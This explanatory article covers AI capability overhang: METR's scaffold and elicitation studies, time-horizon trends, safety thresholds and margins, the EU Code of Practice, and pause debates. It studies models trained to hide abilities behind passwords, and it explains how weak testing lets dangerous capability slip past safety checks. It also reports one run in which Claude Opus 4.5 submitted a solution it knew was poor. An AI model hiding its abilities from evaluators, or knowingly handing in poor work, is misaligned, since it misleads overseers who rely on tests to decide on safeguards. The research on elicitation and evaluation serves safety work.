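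These studies suggest a large overhang existed just before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Base models could already produce much of the necessary reasoning, but too rarely for people to notice in ordinary use. Asking a model to think step by step had drawn out only some of it. This supports Alfour's side, but it also supports the case for a small gap now, because developers already use reinforcement learning on every leading model, and the technique can't release the same ability twice. The evidence comes mostly from small open models, so it is still uncertain how much was hidden in the largest models of 2024.

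### METR's attempts to get more out of finished models

Aschenbrenner's figures for GPT-4 on agent tasks combined OpenAI's post-training with better tools and scaffolds. In March 2024, METR measured the two separately on 195 tasks, including programming, computer administration, web research and rough numerical estimates. Using the same simple scaffold for each model, METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training up to June 2023 added 26 points, about as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step while a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose the best. Together, these changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

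METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. It still expected "substantial headroom to remain", and the reasoning models that appeared later that year suggest it was right, although they weren't simply GPT-4 with more training. METR couldn't try large-scale reinforcement learning because OpenAI's fine-tuning service only let outsiders train a model on examples. A team that fails to improve a model therefore learns much more about its own methods and access than about what the developer could do.

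By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were the obvious scaffolds to test, since each is tuned to its company's own models. METR compared them with its general-purpose scaffolds on tasks used to measure time horizons. To check whether any difference was more than chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of resamples, practically a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold, in which sub-agents advise, propose actions and rate them, in only 14.5%. That result leans towards Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

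Some failures arose because METR's tasks have no user, whereas people normally check on Claude Code and Codex while the agents work. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, even though there was no user. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code could stick to a plan too rigidly. In one run it noticed at the last of four steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might bring moderate improvements. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

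For software tasks, this is good evidence that the choice among today's well-made scaffolds matters little, but it doesn't rule out a much better scaffold that nobody has built. One participant in the discussion of Alfour's post doubted that even the best scaffold available three years later would clearly beat waiting six months for a new model.

### What the time-horizon trend shows about jumps

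If reasoning models drew out a large amount of hidden ability all at once, the time horizons of leading models should have jumped and then resumed growing at the old pace. If developers drew the ability out gradually, or kept finding new ways to improve their models, time horizons should have grown faster than before for a sustained period.

So far, progress looks more like faster growth than large jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Instead, he found somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically.

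METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubles every 210 days. Some forecasters had expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up much of the companies' compute and they could no longer scale it up so quickly. It had not slowed by November 2026.

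Reasoning models probably contributed to the steeper slope, but they can't explain all of it, because progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had already sped up in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model. More recently, AI has begun to speed up AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

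The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That could exaggerate progress around 2024, when leading models were passing through roughly the easier range, but not the rapid growth since.

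Individual jumps are hard to detect. In early 2026 the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, admitted that this was well above her forecast. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict about 8 hours, inside that range.

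Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a real jump. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them. But the jump came with a new model, so it is weak evidence for an overhang. Better evidence would be an older model reaching a similar level with a new scaffold or a little fine-tuning.

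A smooth trend is a good argument against sudden jumps, but a weaker one against a large gap. If people always recognized half of what models could do, the recognized half would still grow smoothly. The trend also mainly covers work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment, and models did much worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

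These results make the reply's upper limit on the gap less reassuring than it was in 2025. The limit assumes that better elicitation could make models do as well on messy work as on checkable work, where their level is now about a working week. The models may simply lack judgment, in which case the true gap is small, but the argument can no longer show this.

### Why the scaffold studies disagree

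METR found almost no difference between scaffolds for Opus 4.5, while Starace's study and the poetry experiment both found large differences for similar models. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

The tasks were very different. METR's were mostly software tasks, where an agent can run its code and see what went wrong. Starace's questions required web research across several sources, where the environment gives less feedback, so a separate agent that checks the work may help more. In the poetry experiment, agents had to keep exploring after their first ideas ran out, so restarting them with a fresh memory was especially useful.

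Starace also turned reasoning off, which left more room for a scaffold to improve performance. GPT-5, one of the two models in METR's comparison, was built to reason and may do much of the planning and checking without a scaffold.

The quality of the baseline matters just as much. METR had worked on its own scaffolds for years, so it was comparing Claude Code and Codex with strong baselines. Starace's ReAct baseline was easier to beat because it lacked some of the other scaffolds' tools. In METR's 2024 tests, versions of two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and LangChain's ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's most basic agent with the same model. A tester who had used either as the baseline would have found a much larger elicitation gap, even though GPT-4 was no more capable.

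The last difference is how heavily developers had trained the models for each kind of work. Companies put enormous effort into programming, and presumably very little into guessing a hidden judge's taste in poems. If training has already drawn out most of a model's programming ability, a new scaffold can add little there, but it could still help a great deal with unfamiliar work. Repeating Starace's experiment with reasoning on and the same tools in every scaffold would help separate these explanations. If most of the gap for Opus 4.7 disappeared, that would support the small-gap view. If the gap survived, reasoning and missing tools could not be the main explanation.

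## Safety tests, thresholds and pauses when ability may be hidden

Before releasing a model, the leading AI companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

A test score shows that a model can do at least that well, but the model might do better with another prompt or scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a company's capability evaluation as a lower bound. Someone may find a better way to use a model months after it goes on sale. The model could then cross a threshold it had scored below, without any retraining, and a government that relied on the first score would have no warning.

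### A worked example

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its testers get a new model to solve 38%, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. Six months later, a university group publishes a scaffold that lets the same model solve 53%.

With 200 tasks, the random error is about 7 points either way, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the low score. Using 2,000 tasks would have cut the error to about 2 points, but the testers would still have measured roughly 38%, because adding tasks doesn't correct for weak elicitation.

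If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can repeat the test with the new scaffold, add safeguards, or withdraw the model. If it is an open-weight model, the new scaffold works on every downloaded copy, and the company can't recall those copies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that developers of open-weight models are obligated to do thorough elicitation testing before release. It also recommends that developers publish how they elicited each score, so that others know which methods haven't been tried.

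Alfour worries that if there is a large overhang, a model may be far past a safety threshold before anyone notices it has crossed. Suppose the company's next model scores 51% with the old scaffold. The company announces that the model has reached the threshold and starts preparing safeguards. With the new scaffold, however, this model might score 66%, and the previous model had already passed 50%. Alfour thinks many safety plans, including "red lines" that no AI may cross, assume that there is no large overhang.

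The 15 points are invented, and real gaps between scaffolds have ranged from almost nothing to more than 15 points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. The lower bound also applies only to the score. A model may solve practice tasks and still be little help in a real attack, so a test can understate a model's skill while overstating its danger. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether evaluations under- or overestimate the risk, partly because they usually test a single tool, whereas an actual project might combine several.

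### How far testers can bound the gap

In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had only about ten days with them. If testers need weeks to learn how to use a new kind of model, they may discover what it can do only after its release.

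In its 2025 evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, METR spent only about one workday per model trying to draw out its abilities, and acknowledged that much better scaffolds might exist. But it started from a scaffold it had already developed, and expected all but one of the models to gain little from a larger token budget.

Researchers can check an elicitation method by hiding an ability on purpose and seeing whether the method finds it. In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. It could also unlock other abilities hidden behind different passwords. When the researchers could score the model's answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement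 learning still often worked.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting still revealed them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on multiple-choice questions. The study recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

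These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had hidden. Someone looking for an unknown ability has to guess what to train for. If the model is better at something than any human expert, good demonstrations may also not exist, and fine-tuning may then be unreliable, according to the 2024 study.

Another approach is to compare testers with the people they stand in for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors who try to misuse a model. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try this and are probably more skilled, so what they achieve is a reasonable upper bound on what those terrorists could do with current methods. But no team can represent the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing methods after the test. Redwood Research suggests forecasting those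 improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeated tests help only while the model stays on secure servers, because the developer can't respond to new results once the model's files have been stolen or released.

### Research that describes older models

Governments also learn about AI from published research, which often describes models that are no longer the best. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in each paper with the strongest public model at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

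The true gap may be much smaller. Most papers don't say when testing took place, so the auditors had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. But those papers may be more careful than most, so the typical gap could lie between the two estimates.

Most of this is not a capability overhang in the strict sense, because it compares different models. The lack of detail about elicitation in the papers is more relevant. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only about a fifth disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet the auditors estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An official who reads that AI fails at some medical task may not realize that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with a single prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that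 a finding isn't wrong just because the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the experiments, and a stronger model might fail too.

### Safety margins and the European rules

A company can allow for hidden ability by acting before a model reaches the threshold. In the invented example, a 15-point safety margin would have required safeguards from 35%, which would have covered the model that scored 38%. A 10-point margin would have started at 40% and missed it. Wider margins catch more such cases, but they also require safeguards for models that would never have reached 50% with any method.

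Companies have said little about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 25% on how it accounts for later improvements. The framework mentioned a "safety buffer" but didn't explain which improvements it covered or which forecasts it was based on. The review also noted that people can often make reasoning models more capable just by giving them more computation, so a buffer that suited older models may be too small for these.

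The European Union has the most detailed rules on this. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. It calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers should match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it is likely to have in real products. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests, which is at least twice as long as METR had to test o1.

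The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but doesn't specify its size. Developers must update their risk report if a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools or more computation per answer. They must also update it if better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the earlier assessment, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If the risk is unacceptable, they must take measures that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

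These duties address most of the problem for models that stay on a company's servers. They do much less for open-weight models, because a recall doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. The six-month schedule also stops applying to a model once its developer has clearly better ones on the market, even though people may keep finding new ways to use the old one.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but the AI Act can still apply to them, in which case they would have to show compliance some other way.

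The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

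Before enforcement began, developers differed greatly in what they disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight of them with the code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation methods, though OpenAI did not always say which methods it used in each test. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none. They may have done work that they didn't report, but three of their five models were open-weight, and testing before release matters most for such models.

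State-of-the-art elicitation is also hard to define. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation as part science and part craft. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute now uses a checklist that covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Its researchers also report methods that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them.

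The institute uses elicitation experiments to study how much attackers with different skills and computing power could get out of a model. It also hopes the experiments can help with forecasting, since what experts can get from today's model with great effort may be easy to get from a later one. Such forecasts would help developers choose a safety margin, but only if future gains resemble those testers already know how to produce.

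### Whether to publish what testers find

People disagree about how much evaluators should publish, because better elicitation also speeds up AI development. In 2023, a researcher who had helped start METR, then called ARC Evals, argued that evaluators should share much more about what models and agents can do, including test results and some details of how the agents work. He thought developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and that evidence of dangerous abilities is one of the main things that moves governments to act.

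He also argued that early work on agents would reduce an overhang. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models and might spend only millions on turning them into agents. If so, a small later investment in agents could bring a sudden, large improvement, and early work would use up some of the easy gains in advance. He roughly guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, and that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost. This calculation leaves out the benefits of better understanding. For sharing information in general, he guessed that those benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from faster progress.

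Alfour sees a dilemma for public evaluators such as METR. If they elicit a model's abilities poorly, they miss important ones and give people false confidence. But if they do it well, they do the AI companies' work for them, in public, and speed up the AI race.

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by publishing a score without the method, or by giving the details only to the developer and a regulator. But the score is then harder for outsiders to check, and competitors still learn from it what is possible. The 2023 argument is also dated, because companies now invest heavily in agents. A public evaluator therefore probably adds little to their progress, but there are also fewer neglected gains to use up early. The case for telling governments what models can do doesn't depend on that calculation and is still strong.

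### What a pause would do

During a pause on large training runs, people would keep finding better prompts and scaffolds for existing models, which would shrink the capability overhang. But chips would probably keep improving too, so the room for larger training runs, known as the compute overhang, would grow. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the same budget would pay for a training run about 5.7 times as large (2^2.5) after a five-year pause. Many of the elicitation methods found during the pause would probably work on the new model too, so the smaller capability overhang would not offset the larger compute overhang.

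Some who think nobody can put an upper bound on what today's models can do expect such a pause to stop less progress than its supporters hope. If elicitation alone could get existing models to automate most AI research, a government that wanted to stop progress would have to restrict post-training, new data and elicitation as well as large training runs. They compare AI to computer chips, which kept improving for decades because engineers had many separate ways to improve them.

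One reply is that chip progress also depended on steadily rising investment, so a government might slow AI by cutting its funding or hardware without policing each method. A counterargument is that investment in chips grew much more slowly than their performance, so flat spending would have slowed progress without ending it. AI could be even harder to slow if it can improve its own software. In one illustration, runaway self-improvement is six months away. Holding compute constant delays it until a year away, and delaying it until ten years away requires cutting resources by at least a factor of ten. Those numbers are guesses, based on the assumption that AI can keep improving itself without more chips.

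Another reply is that extrapolating from trends, with some effort, should give a fairly good idea of whether current models could nearly automate AI research. That is reasonable, but existing trends come from a period when researchers soon moved on to the next model. During a pause, many of them would work on improving existing models instead, so the trends may underestimate what those models could do.

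It is also uncertain whether progress would jump when a pause ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where outside events halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, while jet engines were developed for aircraft. Once record-seekers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without ever quite returning to the old trend. A *discussion of the findings* raised the interwar US navy as another possible partial case.

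AI Impacts suggests several reasons why AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After a temporary halt to some genetic research in 1974, for instance, scientists adopted strict guidelines rather than working as freely as before. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field during a ban, and chip development may slow if AI companies buy fewer chips.

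A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If a pause covered only training, companies would still need chips to run their existing models, so demand might fall less than AI Impacts supposed. AI Impacts examined hundreds of graphs, but few included a pause imposed from outside, so the lack of a clear example is only modest evidence.

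The historical check concerns what happens after a pause ends, but better elicitation would raise performance before then. Alfour thinks people may first notice how large the overhang is during the pause, and he hopes governments will by then be able to withdraw models that prove too dangerous. Governments could order a company to shut down a model on its own servers, but anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep improving it.
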